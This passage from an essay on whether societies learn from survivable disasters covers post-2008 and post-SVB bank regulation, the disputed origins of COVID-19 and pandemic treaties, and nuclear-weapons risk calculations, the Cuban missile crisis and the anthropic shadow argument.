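The majority and the three dissenters agreed in criticising careless mortgage lending, PBS reports. The majority noted that 68 per cent of one risky type of loan from Countrywide and Washington Mutual in 2005 required few or no documents. The dissenters also blamed firms for holding too little capital and relying on overnight loans.

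The causes of the crisis were therefore understood well enough to justify higher capital requirements, but there was no agreement on housing policy, and Dodd-Frank left the future of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac undecided. Unlike the dispute over how water entered the tank at Bhopal, this disagreement was partly about which rules to change.

### Romano and Coffee on laws made in a crisis

Roberta Romano, the legal scholar who proposed sunset clauses, thinks this kind of ignorance is normal after a financial crisis. In *Further Assessment of the Iron Law of Financial Regulation*, she argues that Congress passes major financial laws only in a crisis, when it has little information about what happened. It therefore adopts ready-made solutions that often fit the problem badly. The laws inevitably have flaws because markets keep changing, but America's checks and balances make them hard to revise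 or repeal.

Dodd-Frank fits the first part of this pattern closely, because Congress passed it without waiting for its own commission. Under Romano's proposal, such a law would expire after five or six years. Congress and the president would then appoint independent experts to assess how well the rules had worked, as The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate During a Financial Crisis* (2018) explains.

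Romano (2024) also tested two of the claims behind her theory. She reports that financial crises are associated with new legislation, and that laws passed after crises differ significantly in regulatory impact from laws passed at other times. This doesn't show that the crisis laws are worse, because a crisis may reveal a real need for more regulation. *The Contingent Origins of Financial Legislation* (2021) describes a group of scholars, including Romano, who treat the conditions in which Congress passes a financial law as evidence that the law is flawed. Those conditions are a reason to look for flaws, but they don't prove that a law has any.

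John Coffee, a law professor at Columbia University, argues that reform will come after a crash or not at all. *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2012) summarizes his argument and describes preventing a financial collapse as a "political orphan". Even groups that normally represent investors may side with the banks, because safer banks may lend less. After a crash, reformers briefly have enough support to pass a law. Regulators then implement it half-heartedly and enforce it weakly, and legislators eventually cut it back. Coffee calls this cycle the "regulatory sine curve".

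If he is right, a sunset clause would let the industry win by waiting. Dodd-Frank would have come up for renewal in 2015 or 2016, when the banks would still have been following it closely. In Kahn's counts, newspaper coverage of a disaster disappeared within about three years.

### The 2018 loosening and Silicon Valley Bank

In May 2018 Congress raised the asset threshold at which banks automatically faced the strictest rules from $50 billion to $250 billion. The Senate passed the bill 67 to 31, with support from both parties. Its supporters argued that the rules were expensive and that the failure of a regional bank would not endanger the whole system. In 2019 the Fed adopted a "tailoring rule" that reduced requirements for many large banks. Writing between the two changes, Coffee (2018) called stress testing perhaps the most useful part of Dodd-Frank and its rollback predictable.

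Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), in California, had just over $200 billion in assets. It had put much of its customers' money into long-term securities, which lost value when interest rates rose. Its customers were mostly technology companies, and 94 per cent of the deposits were uninsured, according to The Tribune's *Fed review finds supervisory delays contributed to Silicon Valley Bank failure*. On March 8, 2023, the bank announced a $1.8 billion loss from selling securities. Depositors withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, and the bank expected requests for over $100 billion more. Regulators closed it on March 10.

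Two days later the government promised to repay all deposits at SVB and at Signature Bank in New York, including uninsured ones, and the Fed began a new emergency lending programme for banks. Officials justified these measures by citing the risk to the whole financial system, even though both banks were below the threshold Congress had set in 2018.

The Fed published its first review that April. It was led by Michael Barr, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, who had helped to design Dodd-Frank as a Treasury official. The review blamed the bank's managers for failing to control their risks, and supervisors for missing some of the weaknesses and doing too little about the others (Federal Reserve, 2023). It also blamed the loosening of the rules. Reg Report's *Bank's board, EGRRCPA, supervision lapses played key roles in failure of SVB* (2023) quotes its finding that stricter requirements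 might not have saved the bank but would probably have made it stronger.

The review estimated that in December 2022, three months before the run, SVB would have been about 9 per cent short of the liquid assets that the earlier liquidity rules required. The bank would have had to make up the shortfall. A stress test might have helped less, because the Fed's scenarios in those years assumed that interest rates would fall in a crisis, much as they had in 2008.

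Michelle Bowman, who replaced Barr as vice chair for supervision in 2025, commissioned a second review from an outside firm, Starling. She argued that the first was rushed and limited in scope, and that the passage of time would allow a more objective assessment, according to the Federal Reserve's *Independent Review of the 2023 U.S. Bank Failures*. She announced the preliminary findings on September 18, 2026, but the Fed has not released the full report. NBC Palm Springs' *Federal Reserve Review Finds Supervisors Missed Warning Signs Before SVB Collapse* (2026) reports that supervisors knew or should have known about the bank's main weaknesses by March 2022. They delayed acting partly because some staff thought it safer to do nothing unless they were certain, and partly because it was unclear who could decide. The reviewers concluded that the 2018 changes had not caused the delays.

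Senator Elizabeth Warren called the review an attempt to "rewrite history". In a June letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), senators had already objected that Starling appeared to be closely connected to Randal Quarles, who designed the 2019 loosening as the Fed's vice chair for supervision. They added that Bowman had voted for the loosening. According to another letter from the Senate Banking Committee, both the first review and a separate one by the Fed's inspector general had criticised the tailoring rule.

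The two reviews conflict less than the argument about them suggests. Supervisors may have hesitated for reasons unrelated to the 2018 law, but the bank still had lower capital and liquidity requirements because of the loosening. Coffee's theory can explain the weaker requirements. It also predicts weak enforcement, but the second review attributes the delays to cautious officials rather than pressure from banks. American banking has no permanent, independent investigator like the Chemical Safety Board, and both reviews came from the agency whose supervisors had failed, under officials who had helped make the rules in question.

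### The capital rules in 2025 and 2026

If regulation followed a sine curve, SVB's failure should have led to stricter rules. In 2023, Barr proposed raising large banks' capital requirements by about 20 per cent. The banks fought the plan and persuaded Republicans and dozens of Democrats in Congress to press the Fed to reconsider, according to the newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat. The Fed had not finished the rule when President Trump returned to office in January 2025. The rescue may have weakened the case for reform, because SVB's depositors lost nothing and most of the public had little reason to demand change.

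Regulators then began to loosen the rules. In November 2025 they relaxed a limit on how much the largest banking groups can borrow relative to their total assets. This lowered capital requirements by more than a quarter at the groups' banking subsidiaries, but by less than 2 per cent for the groups as a whole. In March 2026 Bowman proposed changes that would cut large banks' capital requirements by about 4.8 per cent. Barr, who is still a Fed governor, voted against the proposal and warned that it would make the financial system riskier. The Fed aims to finish the rules by the end of the year.

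On September 30 the Fed also completed changes to its stress tests. It must ask for public comment each year on the hypothetical scenarios and on any major changes to its models, according to Diario Libre's *La Fed aprueba cambios en sus tests de estrés bancario* (2026). Comments could expose mistakes in the models, but they also give banks more influence over the test they have to pass. The Fed will average a bank's two most recent results when setting its capital buffer, so that the requirement changes less from year to year. Banks with very large trading operations will face two hypothetical market shocks, and the Fed will count the more damaging one, which could make the test harder for them.

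Bowman argues for a new approach because supervisors had lost sight of the risks that matter most. In *Modernizing financial regulation* she notes that SVB had dozens of unresolved supervisory findings when it failed, so more findings do not mean better supervision. This is a fair criticism of how officials spent their time, but it isn't a reason for banks to hold less capital. The campaign group Better Markets has sued, accusing her of secretly meeting the heads of large banks to manipulate the capital rules. The Fed has asked the court to dismiss the case as premature because the rules are not final, according to *Fed Says Better Markets' Capital Rule Bias Suit Is Premature* (Perera, 2026).

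The loosening since 2018 fits Coffee's theory better than Romano's. Most of Dodd-Frank is still law, as Romano would expect, but regulators set many of the capital requirements and can change them without a vote in Congress. Still, the rules have eroded more slowly than Coffee's theory might suggest. If a bank had to hold capital equal to 12 per cent of its risk-weighted assets, cutting that requirement by 4.8 per cent would leave it at about 11.4 per cent, about twice what the largest banks held in early 2009.

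It is harder to tell whether a change weakens a good rule or fixes a bad one. Regular reviews by people outside the Fed and the banks would help, and they would address part of Romano's concern even if the rules stayed in force until someone voted to remove them. Asharq Al-Awsat reports that most of the banks would rather have a quick vote with Democratic support than hold out for deeper cuts, because a later government would find a bipartisan rule harder to reverse.

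## COVID-19: a disaster survived without agreement on its cause

When Silicon Valley Bank failed, the Fed's reviewers could read the bank's accounts and its supervisors' files. Nobody outside China has had that kind of access to evidence from the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. Doctors in Wuhan noticed a cluster of unexplained pneumonia cases in December 2019. Almost seven years later, scientists and governments still disagree about how the virus, SARS-CoV-2, first infected people.

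Countries reported more than 7 million COVID-19 deaths to the World Health Organization (WHO). That count misses many people who died untested, and people who died of other causes because hospitals were full. Statisticians therefore estimate excess deaths, meaning deaths beyond the number expected without the pandemic. The WHO's *Independent assessment of the origins of SARS-CoV-2* (2025) estimates that the true toll on that basis is at least 20 million. Even the reported figure is more than 200 times the highest estimates of Bhopal's death toll.

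The pandemic was still a survivable disaster, because parliaments, laboratories and health agencies kept working throughout. If surviving a disaster were enough to learn from it, people should have learned a great deal from this one.

### Warnings before 2020

A related coronavirus caused SARS, a disease that broke out in southern China in late 2002 and killed nearly 800 people. Officials soon found the virus in 14 of 18 animals they tested while culling civets and raccoon dogs at a market in Guangdong province. The SARS virus also escaped from laboratories in Singapore, Taiwan and Beijing in 2003 and 2004, and the Beijing escape killed the mother of an infected researcher. By 2004, people knew that a dangerous coronavirus could reach them through the animal trade or a laboratory accident.

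Governments responded to SARS in 2005 by rewriting the International Health Regulations, the treaty that governs how countries report outbreaks. The new rules required countries to notify the WHO within 24 hours of identifying a possible international emergency. But the animal trade continued. Between May 2017 and November 2019, researchers recorded 38 species of live animals on sale in Wuhan, including civets and raccoon dogs.

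In September 2019 the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board, a panel set up by the WHO and the World Bank, warned that a fast-moving respiratory disease could kill 50 to 80 million people. A month later, the United States came first in a ranking of countries by their readiness for epidemics. More than a million Americans then died of COVID-19, the highest reported toll in the world. A country's plans and laboratories were evidently a poor predictor of how well its government would use them.

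### The case for an animal origin

In one account, the virus passed from bats to people, either directly or through another animal, most likely in the wildlife trade. SARS began this way, and so did MERS, a coronavirus disease that people have caught from camels since 2012.

Much of the evidence concerns the Huanan Seafood Market in Wuhan, which sold live wild animals. Of 47 patients who fell ill before January 1, 2020, 55 per cent had links to the market, compared with about 8 per cent of those who fell ill in the next three weeks. Researchers mapped 174 cases from December and found that an unexpectedly large share of the patients lived near the market, even among those with no known connection to it.

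Chinese investigators also took 923 swabs and other samples from the market's stalls, drains and equipment, and 73 tested positive. Some of the positive samples came from stalls where swabs also picked up genetic material from raccoon dogs, which can catch the virus. The samples included both early lineages of SARS-CoV-2. Some geneticists think these lineages entered humans separately, which would be easier to explain if a group of infected animals was on sale than if one laboratory worker fell ill. The White House's *Lab Leak* (2025) argues instead that every case came from a single introduction.

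However, nobody has found an infected animal from before the pandemic. The investigators tested 457 animals in and around the market, and all were negative. This evidence is limited because they tested few of the species most likely to carry the virus, and traders or officials had probably removed many animals when the market closed on January 1. The closest known bat virus shares 96.8 per cent of its genome with SARS-CoV-2. That leaves roughly 950 differences in a genome of about 30,000 letters, too many for it to be the direct source. An infected person could also have brought the virus to the crowded market, and doctors may at first have found more cases nearby because they were looking there.

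### The case for a laboratory accident

In the other account, a researcher caught the virus while collecting samples from animals or working with them in a laboratory. This could have happened even if nobody had altered the virus.

The Wuhan Institute of Virology was one of the world's main centres for research on bat coronaviruses. When the pandemic began, it held a sample of what was then the closest known relative of SARS-CoV-2. SARS-CoV-2 has a furin cleavage site, a short sequence in its spike protein that helps it enter human cells, and none of its closest known relatives has one. In 2018 the institute was a partner in a proposal to an American defence agency that included putting such sites into bat coronaviruses. The agency rejected the proposal, and nobody has shown that the work went ahead.

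In May 2020, analysts at Lawrence Livermore, an American government laboratory, concluded that the conditions for an accidental release of a modified coronavirus had existed at the Wuhan institute, according to U.S. Right to Know's *Newly declassified 2020 intelligence assessment found Wuhan lab’s conditions were ripe*. The Statesman's *Tulsi Gabbard releases declassified COVID-19 files alleging Fauci shaped virus-origin assessments* reports that the analysts gave equal weight to the laboratory and natural explanations.

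Conditions that favour an accident are not evidence that one happened. American intelligence agencies reported in 2023 that they had no direct evidence of a safety incident, or that the virus was in a Wuhan laboratory before the pandemic. Furin cleavage sites also occur naturally in other coronaviruses, including the one that causes MERS. The institute's records could show which viruses it held and whether its staff fell ill. Its representatives told an international team in 2021 that they had followed proper procedures, but the team did not carry out an inspection.

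### What the WHO's advisers could not see

In 2021 the WHO appointed 27 scientists to the Scientific Advisory Group for the Origins of Novel Pathogens (SAGO), which published its assessment on June 27, 2025. The group concluded that the weight of the available evidence suggested an animal origin, but it could not say when, where or how the virus had first infected a person. It could neither confirm nor rule out a laboratory accident. It found no good evidence that anyone had engineered the virus, though it acknowledged that biological data did not exclude this.

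WHO (2025) lists what China had not shared despite repeated requests, including hundreds of genetic sequences from early patients, details of the animals sold in Wuhan's markets, and information about the work and safety conditions in the city's laboratories. SAGO also lacked the data behind American and German intelligence reports. The Chinese government says that its part of the investigation is finished and that the virus arrived on imported frozen food. SAGO found no new evidence for the frozen food claim.

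Scientists have some data from the market, although China released some important genetic data only in 2023. They have almost none from inside the laboratories, so the lack of evidence for a laboratory accident is a weak argument against one. Secrecy is not much of an argument for an accident either, because a government might also want to hide an illegal animal trade that it had failed to stop.

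Even the group could not fully agree. Three members, from China, Russia and Cambodia, asked not to be listed as authors, and a fourth resigned two weeks before publication. One of the remaining authors objected to considering a laboratory accident at all. Global Issues' *Four Years Later, Still No Clarity* (2025) describes widespread criticism that the assessment broke no new ground. Twenty-three of the original members restated the assessment's main conclusion in *COVID's origins*, published in Nature.

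American intelligence agencies are divided too. By January 2025, the CIA had joined the FBI and the Department of Energy in favouring a research accident, but with low confidence. Four other agencies and the National Intelligence Council still favoured an animal origin. These positions come from a memo from that month, quoted in Hart's *The Lab-Leak Memos*, a newsletter article sympathetic to the laboratory account.

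The White House nevertheless presents the laboratory origin as established. In June 2026 Tulsi Gabbard, the outgoing Director of National Intelligence, released hundreds of pages of documents under the headline *Fauci Funded Wuhan Lab Research That Sparked COVID*. Anthony Fauci led the American institute for infectious diseases for decades. In *Tulsi Gabbard’s Fauci Files Don’t Prove What She Says They Prove*, DiResta (2026) disputes the headline's claim and accuses Gabbard of politicising intelligence.

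### Why the remedy depends on the origin

If the virus came from the wildlife trade, governments should control how people farm, transport and sell wild mammals, and regularly test the animals and their handlers. If it came from a laboratory, they should require stricter containment, safer fieldwork and independent inspections, and perhaps ban some experiments. Neither set of measures would prevent an outbreak from the other source.

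People disagreed about how water had entered the tank at Bhopal but agreed on much of what followed, so legislators could limit storage and require working safety equipment. The two accounts of COVID-19's origin have little in common until the virus begins to spread between people. Governments can therefore agree fairly easily on vaccines and monitoring, which help in either case, but they have no shared explanation of the first infection to use in preventing another like it.

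Governments could tighten rules for both the wildlife trade and virology laboratories without knowing how COVID-19 began, because SARS had already spread through the animal trade and escaped from laboratories. But new rules would burden wildlife traders and virologists, and each group can point to the other as the possible source of the pandemic. Regulators also need to know what specifically to fix. After Three Mile Island, they knew that control rooms needed a light showing the real position of the relief valve, but nobody can name the farm or the laboratory procedure that caused COVID-19.

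In February 2020 China banned the trade in most wild land animals for food, and in April 2021 its biosecurity law, which includes rules for laboratories, took effect. But it still allows raccoon dogs to be farmed for their fur, and outsiders have little way to check how officials enforce the ban or the law. In 2025 scientists at the Wuhan institute described experiments with a newly discovered bat coronavirus that can infect human cells. They worked at an enhanced version of biosafety level 2, on a scale that goes up to 4. SAGO urged countries to consider putting such viruses in a higher risk category.

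The US Senate could summon the Titanic's surviving officers, but the WHO cannot compel a government to hand over records. The people and institutions survived COVID-19, but some of the evidence about its cause was lost when the market closed, and China has withheld more.

### The new international rules

In June 2024 the WHO's members amended the International Health Regulations again. They created a higher alert level, the "pandemic emergency", and required each country to name an authority to coordinate its duties under the treaty. The changes took effect for most countries in September 2025, but the United States had rejected them that July.

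Countries adopted a separate Pandemic Agreement on May 20, 2025, but left its most difficult part, an annex on pathogen access and benefit sharing, for later. Under the annex, countries would quickly share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous new pathogens, and companies that used them would share the resulting vaccines, drugs and tests. In a pandemic emergency, participating manufacturers would aim to make 20 per cent of their production available to the WHO. They would donate at least half of that share and sell the rest at affordable prices.

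KBIA's *There's a global pandemic treaty that's signed -- and in 'limbo.'* (2026) explains why the negotiations have stalled. Wealthy countries want scientists to have fast, easy access to the data because it speeds up vaccine development. Poorer countries remember that rich ones bought several times as many COVID-19 vaccines as their populations needed, and they want guarantees before they share anything. Some want to restrict the database to users who register and sign a contract. Nigeria wants technology transfer to be mandatory, not an option that manufacturers select "from a menu", according to Health Policy Watch's *Member States Support Extending Talks on Pandemic Agreement Annex, Propose New ‘Method’*.

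The negotiators missed their first deadline, in May 2026, and gave themselves another year. *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) reports that in September they were still discussing what counts as a "pathogen with pandemic potential". Another two weeks of talks ended on November 13 without a final text. They now aim to finish by May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026).

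Until they do, no country can ratify the agreement, and it takes effect only after 60 have ratified it. It may come into force almost a decade after the first cases, if at all. Neither the agreement nor the amended regulations would let the WHO inspect a market or a laboratory without the government's consent.

The United States will probably not take part. Its withdrawal from the WHO took effect on January 22, 2026, according to *WHO missed another deadline on its pandemic pathogen deal* (2026) by Rebel News, a Canadian outlet critical of the agreement. The American government officially blames a Chinese laboratory for the pandemic, but has left the organisation that was asking China for the laboratory's records.

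### Research rules and money

Gain-of-function research changes a pathogen to give it new abilities, such as spreading more easily or causing more severe disease. Concerns about this research led the United States to pause federal funding for some experiments in 2014, long before COVID-19. It resumed the funding in 2017 with a special review. In May 2024 the Biden administration announced broader oversight, to begin a year later.

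On May 5, 2025, the day before those rules were due to start, President Trump ordered officials to replace them. He also ended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in China and other countries without adequate oversight, and suspended such funding elsewhere until a new policy was ready. The order is one of the clearest attempts since COVID-19 to reduce the risk of a laboratory-made pandemic. But it came more than five years after the outbreak, from a government that had already chosen one account of its origin. It also mainly affects research that the US government funds, and other countries do not have to follow it.

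Governments have spent more on preparing for pandemics, though much less than experts recommended. In 2022 the WHO and the World Bank estimated that poorer countries needed about $10 billion more a year in international funding. The Pandemic Fund, which the World Bank set up that year, had been promised about $2 billion in total by early 2024. Hindustan Times' *WHO chief seeks early adoption of pathogen access system* (2026) lists projects the WHO began after COVID-19, including a centre in Berlin that looks for early signs of outbreaks and a programme in South Africa to spread mRNA vaccine technology. But in August 2025 the American health department cancelled 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth almost $500 million.

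### Did the world ignore the warning?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that building superhuman AI would kill everyone, think COVID-19 shows that people cannot rely on a smaller disaster to make them act. They make this case in *Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Biosecurity experts had warned before 2020 that a laboratory accident could start a pandemic, and COVID-19 may have started that way. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that even a small chance that risky experiments had killed millions of people should have been enough to ban them, particularly since few scientists do this work and, in their view, it has produced little benefit. Yet in August 2025 the research continued "largely unfettered" around the world. They suspect that the problem may even have become harder to solve because it is now a partisan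 issue.

Their argument does not depend on a laboratory origin. Suppose there is a one-in-ten chance (an invented figure) that an accident caused COVID-19. One-tenth of 20 million deaths is 2 million, enough to justify a fairly expensive precaution. But a ban should be judged by the deaths it would prevent in future, and the origin of one pandemic is only part of the evidence about that. Many virologists also dispute that the research has little benefit. They argue that it can show which mutations to watch for, and that a broad ban could stop routine work on vaccines. According to a note in the paper, the United States seemed inclined to stop funding the research, so the warning did have some effect.

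They also judge the response by a single policy, which leaves out the faster development of vaccines. Chinese scientists published the genome of SARS-CoV-2 on January 11, 2020. An American volunteer received the first trial dose of a vaccine on March 16, and Britain approved one on December 2. The previous record for developing a vaccine, for mumps, was about four years. Researchers at Imperial College London estimated that COVID-19 vaccines prevented nearly 20 million deaths in their first year of use.

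Health agencies also learned to look for diseases in sewage, which can reveal an infection before many people see a doctor. The United States began a national wastewater monitoring system in September 2020. After polio paralysed a man in New York State in 2022, sewage samples showed that the virus had spread through several counties. But England stopped routine wastewater monitoring for COVID-19 in March 2022, little more than two years after the pandemic began.

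Governments did learn from COVID-19, but they learned more about responding to a pandemic than about preventing one. Vaccines and monitoring are useful because a pandemic takes months to spread and leaves most people alive to respond. Such improvements would help very little against a failure that removed people's ability to respond, so that kind of failure would have to be prevented.

The vaccines also support some of the paper's advice, to prepare before a warning comes. Scientists could work so quickly because they had spent years developing mRNA technology and studying the spike proteins of the SARS and MERS viruses. But preparation does not explain everything. American officials also had years of experience with rules for gain-of-function research, and in 2020 they could have brought back the 2014 pause in funding for some experiments. Using the vaccine research did not require anyone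 to agree on where the virus came from, or any scientist to give up an experiment.

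## Nuclear weapons: rules made without waiting for a nuclear war

A full-scale nuclear war could kill hundreds of millions of people and destroy the governments that would have to write new rules, so nobody could plan to learn from one. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who studies threats to humanity's survival, argues that trial and error fails for such threats. The people who built and governed nuclear weapons had to rely on calculations, smaller disasters and the scare of the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962.

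### Could a bomb ignite the atmosphere?

In 1942, three years before anyone had built a nuclear bomb, the physicist Edward Teller worried that one might destroy the world. The explosion would be hot enough to fuse some light atomic nuclei, which releases energy. If nitrogen, which makes up most of the air, fused near the bomb and heated the surrounding air enough to fuse too, the reaction could spread through the whole atmosphere. Arthur Compton, one of the leaders of the American bomb project, recalled thinking it would be better "to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to take that chance, according to Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*.

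Other physicists, especially Hans Bethe, soon calculated that it would not happen. The United States exploded the first bomb in the Trinity test in New Mexico on July 16, 1945. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the full argument in a 1946 report.

The reaction can spread only if each newly heated region of air gains energy faster than it loses it. The region gains energy when nitrogen nuclei react with each other, and loses it mainly through radiation from very hot electrons. Air is transparent to this radiation, so the energy escapes instead of heating the next region.

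Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei react, so the three physicists deliberately exaggerated the danger. They assumed two nuclei would react whenever they touched, and all the energy would stay where it was released. Even then, energy losses exceeded gains at every temperature. The margin shrank as the air got hotter, and at about 100 billion degrees the losses were only about 1.6 times the gains, which the physicists found disquieting. But no bomb under consideration could heat enough air to that temperature. That would take a bomb with a volume of more than 1,000 cubic metres, and in such a large fireball the electrons would lose energy even faster.

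They concluded that "no self-propagating chain of nuclear reactions is likely to be started". They still recommended more work, because the argument was complicated and had little experimental support. James Conant, the president of Harvard and a senior adviser to the project, expected a brief flash at the Trinity test. The light lasted so long that for a moment he thought the atmosphere had caught fire.

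### The Castle Bravo miscalculation

On March 1, 1954, the United States tested a new kind of hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago* reports that the laboratory's scientists had predicted a yield of 6 to 7 megatons (a megaton equals a million tons of conventional explosive). The test, called Castle Bravo, yielded 15 megatons. Radioactive fallout spread over 7,000 square miles and reached islanders, American servicemen and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. A member of the boat's crew died that September.

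The usual explanation is that the designers overlooked a nuclear reaction. The bomb's fuel contained two forms of lithium. A neutron hitting lithium-6 produces tritium, a heavy form of hydrogen that fuses easily. The designers supposedly treated the rest of the fuel, mostly lithium-7, as almost inert. But a fast enough neutron can also make lithium-7 produce tritium, giving the bomb more fuel than they had planned for. Brookings' *Castle Bravo* also attributes the error to scientists underestimating how much the lithium fuel would add to the yield.

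Bates and Chadwick (2024), in *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project*, say this explanation is false. They work at Los Alamos, where internal documents had repeated it. Scientists did know very little about the lithium-7 reaction. One of the first published measurements, which appeared on the day of the test, was far too low, and by July the laboratory had raised its estimate more than sixfold. But when Los Alamos scientists simulated the explosion with modern computer codes, lithium-7 made little difference to the yield. Lawrence Livermore, the other main American weapons laboratory, got similar results with its own codes.

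Bates and Chadwick suspect that the original calculations misjudged how materials behave at extreme pressures and temperatures. Few records survive of how scientists resolved the discrepancy at the time, so the real reason "may never be fully understood". Their detailed calculations are in an internal report, so outsiders can't easily check the new conclusion. If they are right, people spent 70 years drawing a lesson from a cause that had little to do with the accident.

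In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord notes that physicists got the calculation about the atmosphere right and the one about Bravo wrong, and he thinks this record is not good enough to bet humanity's future on. Bravo's yield was more than twice the prediction, a larger error than the factor of 1.6 by which energy losses exceeded gains in the hottest air.

The comparison is a little unfair to the physicists of 1946. The Bravo scientists were trying to predict a yield, so they could be wrong in either direction. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller wanted to know whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere, so they could assume the worst wherever they were uncertain. Their conclusion would have held despite many mistakes about nitrogen, but not if they had missed an important reaction or misunderstood how air loses heat.

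Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg made the more general point in a 2010 article that when a calculation gives a tiny chance of disaster, the chance that the calculation is wrong may matter more. Suppose physicists put the risk of an experiment at one in a billion, but one in every thousand such calculations contains a serious mistake. If the risk of disaster is one in a thousand when the calculation is wrong, the overall risk is about one in a million, a thousand times the physicists' figure. Checking the arithmetic again would help less than having another group approach the problem differently.

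### Thirteen days in October 1962

By 1962 the danger came more from governments than from physics. On October 14 an American spy plane photographed Soviet nuclear missile sites under construction in Cuba. President John F. Kennedy announced the discovery on television eight days later and ordered the navy to stop more weapons from reaching the island. On October 28 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to remove the missiles. In return Kennedy promised not to invade Cuba and secretly agreed to withdraw American missiles from Turkey.

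The most dangerous day was probably October 27. A Soviet crew shot down an American spy plane over Cuba and killed its pilot. American sailors dropped small depth charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface, not knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. According to later Russian accounts, the captain considered firing it, and another officer, Vasily Arkhipov, helped calm him. The Americans also did not know that Soviet forces in Cuba already had dozens of short-range nuclear weapons, which the Soviets might have used against an invasion.

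The Cuban crisis and the stuck valve at Davis-Besse were both near misses, but the people they alarmed had very different amounts of power. After Davis-Besse, Babcock & Wilcox's engineers could not get their own company to send out a page of instructions. In the Cuban crisis, the two people with the most power to change policy spent two weeks afraid that they were about to start a war, and much of the world was afraid too.

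### What the crisis caused

Accounts of what followed the Cuban missile crisis usually mention three agreements. The crisis contributed a good deal to the hotline, somewhat to the test ban, and much less to the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons.

The hotline was a direct teletype link between Washington and Moscow. During the crisis, important messages had taken many hours to send, translate and deliver, and the two sides sometimes broadcast them by radio to save time. The governments signed the hotline agreement on June 20, 1963, and the link opened that August. An American disarmament proposal of April 1962 had already called for better communication between governments, but it was one of many pending proposals until the crisis showed why it was needed.

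The Partial Test Ban Treaty, signed on August 5, 1963, banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, but allowed them underground. Los Alamos National Laboratory credits the public outcry over Bravo's fallout with contributing to the treaty. India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a halt to testing a month after Bravo, and formal negotiations began in Geneva in 1958. They stalled over inspections, because an underground test can look like an earthquake on distant instruments. The Americans wanted the right to visit suspicious sites, and the Soviet government thought the visits would be a cover for spying.

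In August 1962, two months before the Cuban missile crisis, the United States and Britain offered a partial ban that needed no inspections, and the Soviet Union rejected it. In July 1963 Khrushchev accepted much the same terms, and negotiators in Moscow finished the text in less than two weeks. The crisis probably helped change his mind, but he also had other reasons, as Soviet relations with China were getting worse and both superpowers had just completed large series of atmospheric tests. This fits Kingdon's account of policy windows well, because the proposal was ready and the crisis supplied some of the political will.

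The Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature on July 1, 1968, almost six years after the crisis. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them. In exchange, they received access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise that the countries with weapons would negotiate in good faith on disarmament. Ireland had proposed such an agreement in 1958, and the United Nations had endorsed the idea in 1961. China's first nuclear test in 1964, and the fear that West Germany might get control of nuclear weapons, did more than the crisis to shape the negotiations. The crisis may have made the superpowers readier to cooperate, but even without it they would have had strong reasons to stop other countries from building bombs.

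### Had the disaster already happened?

An adaptive optimist could object that these rules did follow a disaster. The bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945 killed between 110,000 and 210,000 people by the end of that year, so people in 1962 already knew what a nuclear weapon does to a city. Bravo had also shown that fallout could harm people more than 100 miles away. Governments had avoided a war between two nuclear-armed countries, but they had learned from smaller events that left most of the world unharmed.

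This is a good objection, and it limits what the case can prove. Governments were not acting on theory alone when they regulated nuclear weapons, but the survivable disasters had not been enough to make them act either. In 1946 the United States proposed putting dangerous nuclear work under international control, and the Soviet Union proposed a ban on the weapons. Both governments said they wanted disarmament but could not agree on whether inspections or disarmament should come first. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

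The agreements also did little to reduce the number of weapons. The United States had about 25,000 warheads in 1962 and more than 31,000 in 1967. The Soviet Union had a few thousand in 1962 and about 40,000 by 1986, when the world total reached roughly 70,000. Most of the nuclear tests in history took place after the test ban, nearly all of them underground. The treaty mainly addressed fallout, the harm that Bravo had made visible. It greatly reduced new radioactive material in the air, although France and China did not sign and kept testing above ground for years.

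The hotline addressed the danger of war more directly, and the two governments used it during the Arab-Israeli war of 1967. But it can help only leaders who want to avoid a war and have time to write to each other, and a missile takes about half an hour to fly between the two countries.

### The anthropic shadow

Another explanation for the absence of nuclear war is luck. *We live in the luckiest timeline*, an essay on LessWrong, goes further and claims that people can learn almost nothing about the chance of human extinction from having survived, because those killed in a nuclear war would not be around to count it. On this view, anyone looking back was in a sense bound to find that the Cuban crisis had ended peacefully.

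Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) made an earlier, more careful version of this argument in *Anthropic Shadow*, mainly about natural hazards such as asteroids and supervolcanoes. They use "anthropic shadow" for the part of history that nobody can observe because its events would have prevented any observers from existing. They argue that survivors who estimate a risk from their own past will therefore underestimate it.

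In their main example, a catastrophe has a 50 per cent chance of happening in a given period, and people have a 10 per cent chance of surviving it. Among 1,000 planets like Earth, the catastrophe would miss 500 and hit 500, and people would survive on 50 of those hit. Of the 550 surviving populations, 50, or about 9 per cent, would have a catastrophe in their past. The true chance of 50 per cent is 5.5 times as high as the survivors' history suggests.

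If P is the chance of the catastrophe and Q is the chance of surviving it, the share of surviving populations with a catastrophe in their past is PQ / (1 − P + PQ). The true chance, P, is higher by a factor of (1 − P + PQ) / Q, which grows without limit as Q approaches zero. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that people should have "no confidence in historically based probability estimates" for events that would certainly kill everyone.

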